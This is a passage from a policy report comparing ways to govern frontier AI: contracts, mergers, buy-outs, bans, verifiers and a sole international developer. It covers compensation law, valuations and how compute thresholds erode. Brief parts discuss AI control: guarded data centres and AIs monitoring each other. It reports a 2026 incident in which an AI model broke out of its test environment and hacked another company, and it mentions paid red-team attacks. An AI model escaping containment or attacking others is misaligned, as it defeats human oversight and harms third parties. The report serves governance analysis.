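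To start the merger, one company might commit 1% of its compute, a second would match it, and the first would then go up to 3%. Companies could also sign a contract that takes effect only once enough others have signed. These methods suit chips better than knowledge, because a company can take its chips back if the merger fails, but its competitors will remember any training method it has shown them. Brundage suggests keeping such secrets in separate compartments, though he worries that too much separation would make it harder for outsiders to trust the project.

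He leaves open how the project would sell what it develops and who would get the money. He also suspects that governments would have to grant special permission under antitrust law, which has no exception for safety. A drafter would need a rule for turning each company's contribution into a share of the project. Secret methods would be harder to value than chips, because they have no market price and their owners can't let the others examine them before agreeing on one. The project would not begin as a monopoly, because frontier development might remain legal in countries that had not joined.

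### Purchase or nationalisation

Neither Forethought nor Hausenloy and colleagues propose buying the companies, and Brundage mentions nationalisation only as something companies might join his project to avoid. A purchase would transfer the weights, chips and patents in one transaction, but the researchers could still resign.

An international body has no power to seize property in a member state. The member's government would have to take the company and transfer it to the body, and the owners would sue that government. In the United States, Congress would have to authorise the seizure. When President Truman took over the steel mills in 1952 without such authority, the Supreme Court ruled against him.

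Governments could also pay in shares of the project. Intelsat for AGI would leave 23% of the project's equity for later buyers. The project would have to be worth about $6.1 trillion for that 23% to cover a $1.4 trillion purchase.

### Prohibition

MAGIC would leave companies with narrow systems and whatever they could train below its limit. Hausenloy and colleagues do not discuss compensating the companies. *Taking control* proposes that MAGIC hire researchers from around the world, many of whom would presumably come from the companies.

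A prohibition alone would not quite be enough even for MAGIC, which would begin by experimenting with the largest existing models. Companies own the weights of most of those models, so somebody would have to license, buy or take the weights.

The ban covers training but apparently not the use of models that companies already have. This matters more now than in 2023. Anthropic reports that its own models wrote 90% of the contributions to its code in September 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. A company that kept such a model could still use it to look for better training methods, so a treaty should specify which internal uses remain legal.

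| Model | Weights, chips and patents | Researchers | Who gets compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract (Forethought) | The project owns new models and patents, and companies presumably keep their earlier ones; the draft doesn't settle who owns the chips | They stay with the contractor | The contractor earns a fee, and other companies get nothing |
| Merger (Brundage) | Companies pool them in stages, with ownership still to be settled | They work on the joint project | Still to be settled |
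| Purchase | The buyer owns everything | They may move to the project or leave | Shareholders |
| Prohibition (Hausenloy and colleagues) | Companies keep what they have, and MAGIC owns what it builds | Some join MAGIC, and others do permitted work | Nobody, unless the law requires it |

### When a government has to pay

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires "just compensation" when the government takes private property for public use. The requirement is clearest when officials physically take something. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay for raisins it required farmers to hand over. A government that seized chips would probably owe their owners the market value too.

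The Supreme Court has treated banning a use of property differently from taking the property. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a brewer owned a building worth $10,000 as a brewery and no more than $2,500 for anything else when Kansas outlawed making alcohol. The Court awarded him nothing because the state had only banned a use it considered harmful and had not taken the building.

For less clear cases, American courts weigh three considerations from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978): the size of the loss, the investors' reasonable expectations, and the nature of the government's action. AI companies could show an enormous loss, but their investors would have more trouble showing that their expectations were reasonable. Goel reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus of catastrophic or existential risks from advanced AI and of "disproportionate regulatory action" against the company.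 Someone who bought shares after reading that could hardly claim to be surprised by regulation.

A forced merger would be easier to challenge than a ban. The Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), and a law that made a company reveal its training methods to competitors would destroy the methods' value as secrets.

Foreign shareholders may have another remedy. Many investment treaties let them take a government to international arbitration if it expropriates their investment, directly or through measures with the same effect. South Korean investors have this right against the United States under a trade agreement, but British and Japanese investors do not. Under the US model treaty of 2012, non-discriminatory rules to protect public welfare amount to expropriation only in rare circumstances. A tribunal used similar reasoning in 2005 when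 it rejected the Canadian company Methanex's claim over California's ban on a petrol additive.

A monopoly might not count as "non-discriminatory". If a treaty bans frontier work but hires one company to do it, the other companies have a stronger complaint than if the ban had no exceptions. Safety rules can also cost a government money in countries that protect owners more strongly. In 2021 Germany agreed to pay four power companies about €2.4 billion over its early closure of nuclear plants, in a settlement that also ended an arbitration claim by the Swedish company Vattenfall.

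A general ban on frontier training would therefore probably require no compensation in the United States, but no court has decided such a case about AI.

### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The closest precedent, the U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, combined ownership, contracts and prohibition. It gave a new Atomic Energy Commission ownership of all plutonium and enriched uranium in the country, and of every plant that produced them except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. This exception was a kind of capability threshold. Private companies could keep uranium ore but needed a licence to transfer it after mining.

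The Commission could run the plants itself or hire companies to do so, as the army had during the war. General Electric took over the plutonium works at Hanford in 1946. A contractor had to accept frequent inspections and could not subcontract the work without permission.

Congress cancelled patents on inventions useful only for making bomb material or weapons, and promised their owners just compensation. It allowed no new patents of this kind, but inventors who reported a discovery could apply for an award. The Commission could license others to use patents on peaceful inventions, with a reasonable royalty for the owner. AI patents could be divided the same way, though it may be hard to tell a method that helps only with frontier training from one that improves all software.

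The rule on compensation disputes would also be useful. An owner who rejected the Commission's price for seized property received half that price at once and could sue for the rest, so the dispute did not delay the transfer. The Act also let any later treaty override conflicting provisions, which left room for the international Authority then under discussion at the UN.

The Act shows how a state can employ private companies inside a monopoly once it has the essential property, but it is nearly useless as a guide to the cost of acquiring an industry. The government had paid for the wartime plants and already owned them, whereas AI companies own their models and patents and own or rent the chips.

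### A buy-out, a contract and a ban in figures

Anthropic's share sale allows a rough comparison. Its annualised revenue, a projection from recent sales, was about $81 billion at the end of October 2026. CIOL's *Anthropic Eyes $1.4 Trillion IPO, but Can AI Growth Justify the Cost?* gives revenue of $33.24 billion and an operating loss of $1.26 billion for the first nine months of the year. This report treats all these figures as unaudited, because companies normally publish such interim figures before an audit.

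At $1.4 trillion, investors would be paying about 17 times annualised revenue, mostly for expected growth. The table shows what the company would be worth at three levels of revenue if a ban ended frontier training but let it sell its existing models. The calculation assumes a profit of 25% of sales and a valuation of 15 times profit, which investors might pay for a company that no longer grows.

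| Yearly revenue after the ban | Profit | Value of the company | Fall from $1.4 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40.5 billion (half of the unaudited October figure) | $10 billion | $152 billion | 89% |
| $81 billion (unchanged) | $20 billion | $304 billion | 78% |
| $162 billion (double) | $41 billion | $608 billion | 57% |

The loss in the middle case is close to the 75% that the brewer lost in Kansas. In that case, a government would save about $1.1 trillion by announcing the ban before buying the company. But it should not count on the lower price, because owners would reply that the ban and the purchase were one plan. American courts generally disregard changes in value caused by the government's own project, and the US model treaty excludes any change that occurs because an expropriation has become known.

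The valuation date matters because AI companies' valuations can change quickly even without a ban. Investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. In the autumn, some of them lowered their estimate from roughly $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). A treaty that provides for purchasing companies should specify how to value them, such as by their average price over the year before negotiations became public.

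Contracting with a company looks far cheaper than buying it. The one-gigawatt project estimated earlier costs about $13 billion a year, and US law limits the fixed fee on cost-based research contracts to 15% of the estimated cost. At the maximum fee, the project would pay about $15 billion a year, of which the contractor would keep $2 billion. A buyer would also have to pay the running costs, but it would own the company's existing business and its revenue.

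A profit of $2 billion a year is worth only about $29 billion to shareholders at 15 times profit. Even a project ten times as large would add about $250 billion, less than a quarter of what shareholders lose in the middle case. The contract is cheap because the ban has removed the companies' better alternative, so they would probably fight the ban or demand commercial rights in return for their help.

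The calculation also leaves out what the company owes. Mint puts Anthropic's long-term purchase commitments and leases at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing. About half is due through 2030, which works out to more than $100 billion a year and exceeds the company's current revenue. Under a ban, it might go bankrupt unless its suppliers released it from these commitments. Some of those suppliers, including Alphabet and Microsoft, have also agreed to invest in it, so they could lose both their sales to the company and any money they had invested.

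A sole developer could take over these contracts. It would get computing capacity without waiting years for new buildings, and the company would be freed of its heaviest obligation. This seems a better use of public money than paying shareholders for growth that the treaty forbids, although it would cost about as much as the ten-gigawatt project.

### Companies under a verifier

Under a verifier, companies keep their weights, chips, patents and customers. But if the verifier enforces a total ban, their shares lose about as much value as under a sole developer, because the loss comes from ending frontier training. Under MIRI's draft treaty, companies could still sell access to existing models, but Scher expects investment in the restricted fields to shrink.

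With a verifier, shareholders would keep the chance that the limits will be lifted, which a permanent monopoly would deny them. If investors in the middle case saw a one-in-four chance of returning to the old price, the company would be worth about $578 billion, before any discount for the wait. They would have a strong reason to lobby for an early end to the limits. The verifier should not let officials who own shares in the companies or hope to work for them decide when the limits end.

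A verifier that licenses large training runs would cost investors much less than a sole developer would. Companies would face delays, inspections and sometimes a refused license, but they could still grow. Established companies might gain, since they could afford the safety tests more easily than newcomers.

### Private interests inside the monopoly

The best argument for contracts is that much of a company's knowledge is not written down. Teams know which experiments failed and how to keep a large training run from breaking down. A government that seized the files might lose the people who understood them, whereas a contract keeps the team together and gives its managers a reason to help.

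An agreement with an AI company may need the consent of only a few people. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a share with 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and four of them can decide how to cast those votes. A government that persuaded four founders could probably get the company's cooperation, though outside shareholders might still sue.

A contractor with its own investors may have commercial interests that conflict with the organisation's aim of putting safety first. It would gain from an early release if it hoped to sell the product, and its staff might carry methods from the project to the commercial side of the business. It could also become so hard to replace that governments would hesitate to punish it.

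The arrangements of 1946 dealt with part of this by keeping the plants in public hands, so that the government could change contractors, though doing so had drawbacks. When Union Carbide took over the Clinton Laboratories at Oak Ridge, it promised to emphasise basic research, but Hewlett and Duncan write in *Atomic Shield* that the change did not inspire confidence among scientists.

For AI, a fixed fee that doesn't depend on sales or release dates would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. The project should also own the machines and have the right to offer the contractor's staff jobs under a successor contractor. Companies will ask for more, as the figures above suggest. Bonuses for meeting safety and security targets would be a safer concession than rights to the product.

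### Rules for researchers

Hausenloy and colleagues propose prison terms for staff who disclose MAGIC's secrets, to stop departing researchers from taking its methods elsewhere. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the penalty depend on intent. Someone who disclosed atomic secrets to injure the United States could face death or life imprisonment, while someone who only had reason to believe the disclosure would injure it faced up to ten years. Neither rule covered a person with no reason to expect harm. That limit would be worth copying, because scientists who fear prison for any careless remark will stop discussing safety problems with outsiders.

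MAGIC's non-compete clause, which would bar former staff from working on similar projects, is harder to justify. If the monopoly holds, former staff will have no lawful frontier project to join, so the clause would mainly keep them out of permitted work on narrow systems or safety. California, where many AI researchers live, also refuses to enforce most non-compete clauses, and MAGIC would need a treaty or federal law to override it. In 1946 Congress chose a more precise rule, which forbade anyone to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing bomb material abroad. A similar ban on helping with unauthorised frontier training would apply to everyone, including researchers who had never worked for MAGIC.

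If a waiting period is still necessary, the developer should pay for it. A developer with 2,000 staff, of whom 10% leave each year, would have 400 people on paid leave at a time if the wait were two years. At $1 million per person per year, this would cost $400 million a year, about 3% of the one-gigawatt project's budget.

Background checks could also delay the start. The Act required the FBI to investigate people before they saw restricted data, but let wartime staff keep their access during their investigations. An AI project that took over existing teams would need a similar exception, with closer supervision until the checks were finished.

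The researchers whom the sole developer doesn't hire may be the greater danger, because they have the skills a covert project needs and will no longer be able to work in their field. If the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers and the sole developer hires 2,000, about 3,000 will be in this position. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Community, Japan and Russia set up a centre in Moscow that paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. An equivalent for AI that paid all 3,000 researchers their full $1 million a year would cost $3 billion a year, about 0.2% of the price of buying Anthropic.

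## How a verifier could end the acute risk period

The limits a verifier checks end the danger only if something else changes while they are in force, and drafters have given that change little thought. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) compares eight arms-control and environmental agreements. None states the conditions under which it would end because it had achieved its purpose, and most only have rules for how a member may leave.

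A verifier's limits on AI could lead to the end of the acute risk period in four ways. Researchers could learn to make advanced AI safe, and governments could then license it. Governments could let AI improve in agreed steps while safety research continues. They could ban the dangerous systems permanently. Or they could use the time gained by the limits to protect society against misuse and against AI systems that escape human control.

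| Route | When the limits rise | Who certifies it | Who then builds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for safety research (MIRI draft) | When experts agree that they can align superintelligence, and controls on misuse are strong | The United States and China, by consensus | Possibly one globally monitored project |
| Agreed steps (Plan A) | When guards and monitoring can contain the next generation of AI; superintelligence must wait for proven alignment | The American and Chinese governments, together | Existing companies |
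| Permanent ban | Never | Nobody | Nobody, except for permitted systems |
| Protecting society | When defences can withstand the next generation of AI | Unsettled; inspectors could run test attacks | Licensed companies |

### Waiting for safety research

Scher and colleagues give their agreement unlimited duration, and its articles on duration and revision set no conditions for lifting the limits, though they discuss possible conditions separately. Alignment research would need a years-long record of solving problems, and experts would have to agree that its methods work for superintelligence. Controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems would have to be strong. The world might also need a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. Governments could add other conditions, such as ones about unemployment or the concentration of power.

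The United States and China, as the members of the Executive Council, would certify all this. Either could veto a higher threshold and so keep the limits in force. All parties would meet every three years to review the agreement, but only the council could change it.

Finke recommends a deadline instead. The agreement would end after five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic social change, and the member states would have to accept them. If the states couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

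A deadline would give negotiators a reason to finish, but a government that wanted the limits gone could reject every proposal until they expired. Finke also admits that developers who expected a time limit to expire could spend the time preparing to expand. Limits with no end date seem safer, if the treaty also requires somebody to draft the conditions by a fixed date.

Experts could advise on whether researchers had met the conditions. Finke considers asking a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, but expects governments to resist being bound by the answer. Narrower questions would be easier to judge. A developer might have to prove mathematically that a system can't produce certain harmful outputs, or explain the system's outputs entirely in concepts that people understand.

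Another test would pay attackers to make the system misbehave. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours on this and none succeeded in all ten test cases. When the researchers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people succeeded in all ten within five days. So a system can pass a serious test and still be unsafe, and a treaty should not rely on a single test.

The length of the wait depends on whether people can solve alignment without building stronger AI to help them. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, told 80,000 Hours that a decade would probably not be enough if only humans did the research. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers, as able as people but thinking 100 times faster, could plausibly finish in a few years. Scher and colleagues consider it irresponsible to rely on that, because early AGIs might be unable to solve the problem and people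 might be unable to trust or control them. If both are right, human-only research would require a ban lasting decades, and using AI to shorten it would be dangerous.

### Plan A's timetable and odds

Plan A takes that risk in stages. *AI 2040* presents the delay of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 as a recommendation, not a prediction. *Introducing Plan A*, whose author stresses that he speaks only for himself, describes the steps:

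- **Late 2020s:** The two governments make their deal, locate nearly all AI chips and move them to monitored data centres.
- **Early 2030s:** Companies train stronger models below a ceiling on capabilities. Both governments raise the ceiling at the same time and by the same amount.
- **Mid-2030s:** The governments stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs work on alignment.
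- **Around 2040:** Once the governments are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, they give them the final say over matters such as the use of nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards.

The last step could take much longer. *Introducing Plan A* explains that superintelligence follows quickly for the sake of the story, and that governments should wait until 2100 if the aligned AIs advise it. According to 80,000 Hours, the plan also lets the mid-2030s pause continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved.

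Until about 2040, safety would rest mainly on control, which means preventing an AI from doing harm even if it wants to. The AIs would stay in guarded data centres with outside connections so slow that copying out the model weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Governments would therefore only have to certify that an AI could not escape or do serious damage, which is easier to test than whether it has good intentions.

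Containing the models may still be too hard. In 2026 an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face. Plan A's data centres would be much better guarded, but they would also hold much more capable models.

The two governments would certify their own companies' progress, with other countries as little more than observers. Both governments would have strong reasons to be lenient. In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, and the rest depend on a public dividend that rises with the production of compute, so a government that held back AI would also limit its voters' incomes. Plan A would probably be safer if an independent body had to approve each rise in the ceiling, although it avoids a global regulator to make the deal acceptable.

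80,000 Hours reports that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Even if it happens, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15%. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. These are guesses about unprecedented events, and the authors recommend the plan because they think the alternatives are worse. Because the odds are low, drafters have reason to write provisions that would still be useful if governments adopted only some of them.

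### A permanent ban

A permanent ban needs no conditions for raising the limits and nobody to certify that they have been met. Finke cites Aguirre as arguing that people should never develop certain levels of AI. Companies could still build systems below those levels.

International law allows a permanent treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal normally binds its members until all of them agree to end it. A member may still be able to leave if circumstances change fundamentally in a way that nobody foresaw. Finke finds such cases hard to anticipate but gives one likely example, in which a state outside the treaty gains a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. Members could therefore leave a "permanent" ban just when an outside state was close to building such AI.

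The Biological Weapons Convention shows that such a ban can stay in force for decades while one of its most powerful members breaks it. The convention has unlimited duration and 189 parties, none of which has used its right to withdraw. Yet Boris Yeltsin, then president of Russia, admitted that his country had violated it.

The ban would also give up any help advanced AI might provide against other dangers. *Introducing Plan A* argues that the total risk from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics grows the longer people wait, and it therefore supports a delay of decades but not centuries. The argument is reasonable, but it depends on advanced AI reducing those dangers, and AI might just as well increase them, for example by helping someone engineer a pandemic.

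### Protecting society during the pause

Governments could also use the time to reduce the harm dangerous AI could do. They could repair the software that runs hospitals and power grids, prepare vaccines, and plan for mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues include joint protection of critical infrastructure in the fifth stage of their path to superintelligence. Finke suggests that, before the limits rise, each member could be required to submit a plan for coping with advanced AI at home and abroad.

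Unlike inspections, many of these protections would remain if the treaty collapsed. If a power company had repaired its software, for example, the repairs would still work after the inspectors left, although the company would have to keep up with new attacks.

Scher and colleagues doubt that defences can be enough. Some attacks are much cheaper than the defence against them, and biological weapons may be an example. Even if defenders would eventually win, attackers may get the new tools first. A superintelligence might also invent kinds of weapons that nobody had prepared for. Kokotajlo thinks people can mostly manage misuse by weak actors, except for biological weapons. Better defences could therefore justify somewhat higher limits for systems whose dangers people understand, but they are a poor reason to permit superintelligence.

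Certifying that society is ready would be difficult. One simple measure is the number of incidents in which AI causes harm. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. But a year with few incidents under the limits would be little evidence of what stronger systems might do, and Finke points out that someone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents deliberately. A better test might be to let inspectors attack copies of important computer networks with the strongest permitted model before each rise in the limits. If the defences failed, licensed companies would have to wait for the higher limits.

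### How fast a threshold loses force

All of these routes take years, and a compute threshold gets weaker in the meantime. If the compute needed to build a given system falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 4 × 10²¹ after five years (10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵), which four chips could supply in a month. Under the MIRI draft, the owner of those chips would not have to register them or ask permission for the run.

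Other estimates put the rate higher. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5 times a year from the length of the tasks that AI models can complete, so its figure includes gains from post-training. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares the compute behind individual models of similar ability. It finds that the compute needed falls by a factor of between 2 and 400 a year, with a median of around 10, but warns that the data are few and the method is quite unreliable. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year across several studies.

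The table repeats the sum for four rates. It assumes that a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | FLOP needed after five years | Hardware needed | Time until one chip could do it in a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4 × 10²¹ | Four chips for a month | 6.3 years |
| 3.5 times | 2 × 10²¹ | Two chips for a month | 5.5 years |
| 10 times | 10¹⁹ | One chip for seven hours | 3 years |
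| 60 times | 1.3 × 10¹⁵ | One chip for three seconds | 1.7 years |

The last row is absurd, which suggests that a rate measured over a short period can't continue for five years. Seven hours on one chip also seems doubtful. But even two years at the tenfold rate would cut the compute needed to train a system from 10²⁴ FLOP to 10²² FLOP, the level at which monitoring only begins under the MIRI draft.

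Systems that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train already exist, and the drafters worry about much stronger ones. Nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, but suppose it would need 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods. If that requirement fell threefold a year, it would drop below 10²² FLOP in about ten and a half years. If it fell tenfold a year, it would take five years. The MIRI thresholds would last roughly that long if researchers kept improving their methods and nobody lowered the thresholds.

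Two other trends could shorten this time. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year, so more people could afford the necessary chips. They also expect AI systems to take over much of the work of improving training methods, which could make the computing requirement fall faster than it ever has.

Lowering the thresholds helps only up to a point. *The Closing Window* notes that compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. A sole developer relies on the same kind of limit to protect its monopoly, and Hausenloy and colleagues concede that a compute threshold may become unviable.

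### Whether limits on research would slow the decline

Supporters of the MIRI draft reply that the decline is not inevitable, because researchers cause it by inventing better methods and testing them in experiments. The treaty would restrict both the research and the chips. Evidence suggests that restricting chips alone would not be enough.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) finds that eight H100s would have been enough for half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. A cap equal to the compute behind GPT-2, a language model from 2019, would also have allowed half of the 36 innovations in the study. Barnett concludes that caps on compute are unlikely to slow progress dramatically. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) similarly finds that some advances don't depend on large amounts of compute, so developers could keep improving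 models without crossing a compute threshold.

The study also found that, among innovations that needed significant resources, the amount required doubled each year. If that continues, a fixed cap on experiments would block a growing share of new methods, which could help a verifier.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) gives more reason to expect a slower decline. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed important innovations from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed. The innovations they removed, together with others they did not test, accounted for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale. Much of the remaining gain came from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The most important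 was the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer.

A treaty would stop training runs from growing, so if past efficiency gains depended on ever larger runs, a cap on compute would remove part of those gains even without a ban on research. A gain of 100 times over 11 years is about 1.5 times a year. At that rate, a system that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would still take about 1.2 × 10²³ after five years, which 120 chips could do in a month.

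That figure is probably too optimistic. The experiments used models with at most 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), far fewer than a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would have. At the scale of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues, partly by extrapolating, could account for a 3,360-fold gain. They attribute most of it to the switch to the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data. If a few large discoveries drive progress, the requirement might barely fall for years and then fall suddenly, which would be harder for a verifier to manage than a steady decline.

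No country has tried banning AI research, so there is almost no direct evidence of how such a ban would work. If criminal penalties cut research effort to 10% of its earlier level (the upper end of Scher's speculative guess) and progress slowed in proportion, five years under the ban would bring about as much progress as six months did before. The system that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train would still take about 6 × 10²³ FLOP after those five years. But a secret state project might employ some of the best researchers, and it would need only one important discovery.

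Governments could also reduce the number of chips and let research continue. One participant in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's Plan A announcement suggested that heavy restrictions on compute supply alone might gain 15–30 years. This would interfere less with free speech than a ban on research, but Barnett's findings make it look risky because many useful experiments need so few chips.

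### Does a verifier only postpone the danger?

Critics object that a verifier only postpones the danger. *Introducing Plan A* explains why a long delay could make it worse. Agreements between rivals tend to break down. A covert project could keep working with chips that inspectors had missed. Training may also come to need so little computing power that a university's computers are enough. If a treaty collapsed after 20 years, governments could end up in the race they had tried to avoid, with better methods and more competitors.

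Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They expect that leaders may one day have to choose between the risk of keeping the agreement while a covert project builds superintelligence and the risk of abandoning it and building superintelligence themselves. If that happened, the verifier would have postponed the danger but not ended it.

Defenders of a verifier can answer that ending the acute risk period doesn't require anyone to build anything. The period ends when something reliably prevents a catastrophe, and a regime that lasts long enough could do that. Much depends on how well the regime restrains research. At the ordinary rate of progress, the compute requirement falls threefold a year, or 243-fold in five years. If a ban cut progress to a tenth of that rate, the same fall would take 50 years, enough time for several generations of researchers to work on alignment.

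A long halt might also allow wiser people to decide whether to build superintelligence at all. Another participant in the same discussion proposed using a halt of more than 25 years to develop technologies that raise human intelligence for this purpose. One of Plan A's authors replied that such technologies were very unlikely to reach most people even within 60 years. But the authors also describe Plan S, a much longer halt, and one of them wrote that it might be better than Plan A.

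The objection seems right about a verifier that limits only compute, because its thresholds would eventually have to fall low enough to cover ordinary computers. A verifier that also stopped most research could last much longer, but its inspectors could not safely leave until governments made a lasting change, by solving alignment, building defences that work, or dismantling the chip industry. A country might need a decade or more to rebuild that industry, so dismantling it would probably come closest to letting inspectors leave without new science. It would also impose an enormous cost on the rest of the economy.

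### Early signs of failure

Inspectors could notice a failing regime before it collapsed. Under the MIRI draft, the Technical Body may test any declared model trained within the limits. If a model trained with 10²² FLOP matched one that took 10²³ FLOP two years earlier, the compute needed for that performance would have fallen by a factor of about 3.2 a year, and the limits on research would clearly not be working. The Technical Body should also retest old models, because new prompting methods can reveal abilities that nobody had noticed.

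The test results would need a quick response, because in the three years between review conferences the requirement would fall 27-fold if it fell threefold a year, and 1,000-fold if it fell tenfold a year. To avoid waiting for a conference, a treaty could include a formula that lowered the thresholds each year by the amount the tests had measured, unless both the United States and China voted to leave them unchanged. No official would have to declare an emergency, and neither government could prevent the reduction by doing nothing.

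Tests of declared models can't show what a covert project has achieved, so inspectors would also have to watch how governments behave. Missing paperwork can be an early warning. Members of the Paris climate agreement had to submit new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September. If states were equally late with their chip registers, inspectors would soon lose track of the hardware.

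New data centres outside the treaty would be more urgent. Finke reports that the fastest frontier data centre took about four months to build, and therefore recommends letting members leave the agreement at four months' notice. The MIRI draft requires 12 months' notice. The shorter period would let members respond quickly to an outsider's new data centre, but it would also let a member that had prepared in secret leave before the others could do much about it. Members would be safer with the longer period and monthly reports on outsiders' large chip purchases.

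Slow safety research would be easier to overlook, since nobody would have broken a rule. The treaty should require researchers to publish, within perhaps two years, the tests a system would have to pass before the limits could rise, and to report their progress every year after that. If they could not agree on the tests, or if the results stopped improving, governments would know to spend more on the research or prepare for a much longer ban.

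## How a sole developer could end the acute risk period

Supporters of a sole developer want the international body to end the danger itself, by building advanced AI before anyone else and making it safe. Their plan has four steps:

1. A monopoly removes the competitors that would otherwise hurry the developer.
2. The developer can therefore slow down or stop at dangerous points.
3. It uses the time to make a system that is safe.
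4. That system, or something made with it, keeps others from building an unsafe one.

Each step depends on the ones before it. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of succeeding after the earlier ones succeeded, the whole plan would have about a 41% chance of working (0.8⁴). Nobody knows the real chances, and they differ between versions of the plan.

### Whether a monopoly ends the race

Competition can weaken a company's promises about safety. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points out that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single project could fix one set of limits without worrying about being outpaced. The paper discusses a US government project, but an international monopoly would have the same advantage.

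A sole developer has a smaller advantage if the alternative is a group of well-regulated companies. Forethought notes that regulation could also slow a race between companies, and that teams inside a single project may race one another. Competition sometimes improves safety, because companies examine their rivals' systems and publish safety research to look responsible.

A monopoly within one coalition would still have competitors outside it. If Western countries merged their projects, China might merge its own, perhaps more efficiently, and try harder to steal the Western model weights. Forethought can't tell whether the American lead would grow or shrink. MAGIC would avoid this problem only if every country with a serious AI industry joined.

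### How long the developer could pause

Forethought thinks the ability to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems are improving AI. In one scenario it considers, training methods might become 100,000 times more efficient within a year. At that pace, one month would bring as much progress as ten and a half months at the threefold yearly rate assumed earlier.

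The same speed would shorten the time a developer could pause before a rival matched its model. The table shows how long that pause could last if the rival knew the same methods as the developer but had fewer chips.

| Developer's advantage in compute | Rival's methods improve 3 times a year | Rival's methods improve 100,000 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 12 months | 1.1 months |
| 10 times | 25 months | 2.4 months |

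Pauses of several months are therefore realistic only if rivals have not automated their own research. If only the developer has automated researchers, the middle column applies and the developer has a year or two. If a rival has built or stolen similar ones, the developer has less than three months, even with ten times as much compute.

The developer also has to be willing to use the time. Forethought warns that a project founded to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. MAGIC's founders would find slowing down easier, because they would have told their voters from the start that the project would go slowly.

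A short pause may not be enough for governments either. Forethought has separately proposed that the United States stop frontier development for one month once AI crosses agreed capability thresholds, and invite other countries to draft treaties for what follows. In 1946 the UN Commission spent half a year on a single technology without producing a treaty. A month would probably be enough only if governments had drafted most of the text beforehand.

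### Building AGI sooner in order to slow down later

The larger training runs that Forethought wants would bring AGI sooner. Forethought accepts that in exchange for giving the developer more control, including the ability to stop and start.

The assumptions behind the table also determine how much earlier AGI would arrive. If methods improve threefold a year, a training run three times larger produces a given model a year early, and one ten times larger produces it about two years early. The project would have the same lead over developers who continued at the old pace. If it used that entire lead for pauses, it would build superintelligence no sooner than companies would have, but a year or two of the wait would come after AGI instead of before it.

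Moving the wait could be worthwhile, because researchers learn more from a system they can test than one they can only imagine. They could also use the AGI for safety research. But everyone else would lose that year or two of preparation. Governments would have less time to repair vulnerable software or plan for unemployment, and most safety researchers would work outside the project and might never see its models.

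Without a pause, the project would only bring AGI sooner. A drafter who accepts larger training runs should therefore write the pause into the treaty, for example by requiring the project to stop for a minimum number of months once a model can do most AI research. Members could vote to extend the pause but not to shorten it.

### MAGIC's sequence

Hausenloy and colleagues don't need a lead over competitors, because they assume that the ban on other developers holds everywhere. MAGIC would work in this order:

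1. Researchers experiment with the largest existing models and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known limits.
2. They build models that match existing ones and are provably safe.
3. They use narrow systems for particular scientific tasks, such as medical research, and check the results for dangers before releasing them.
4. If the systems prove safe enough, they slowly move on to more capable, general-purpose ones.
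5. Whenever they cannot prove a system safe, they stop building and wait for new evidence or a breakthrough.

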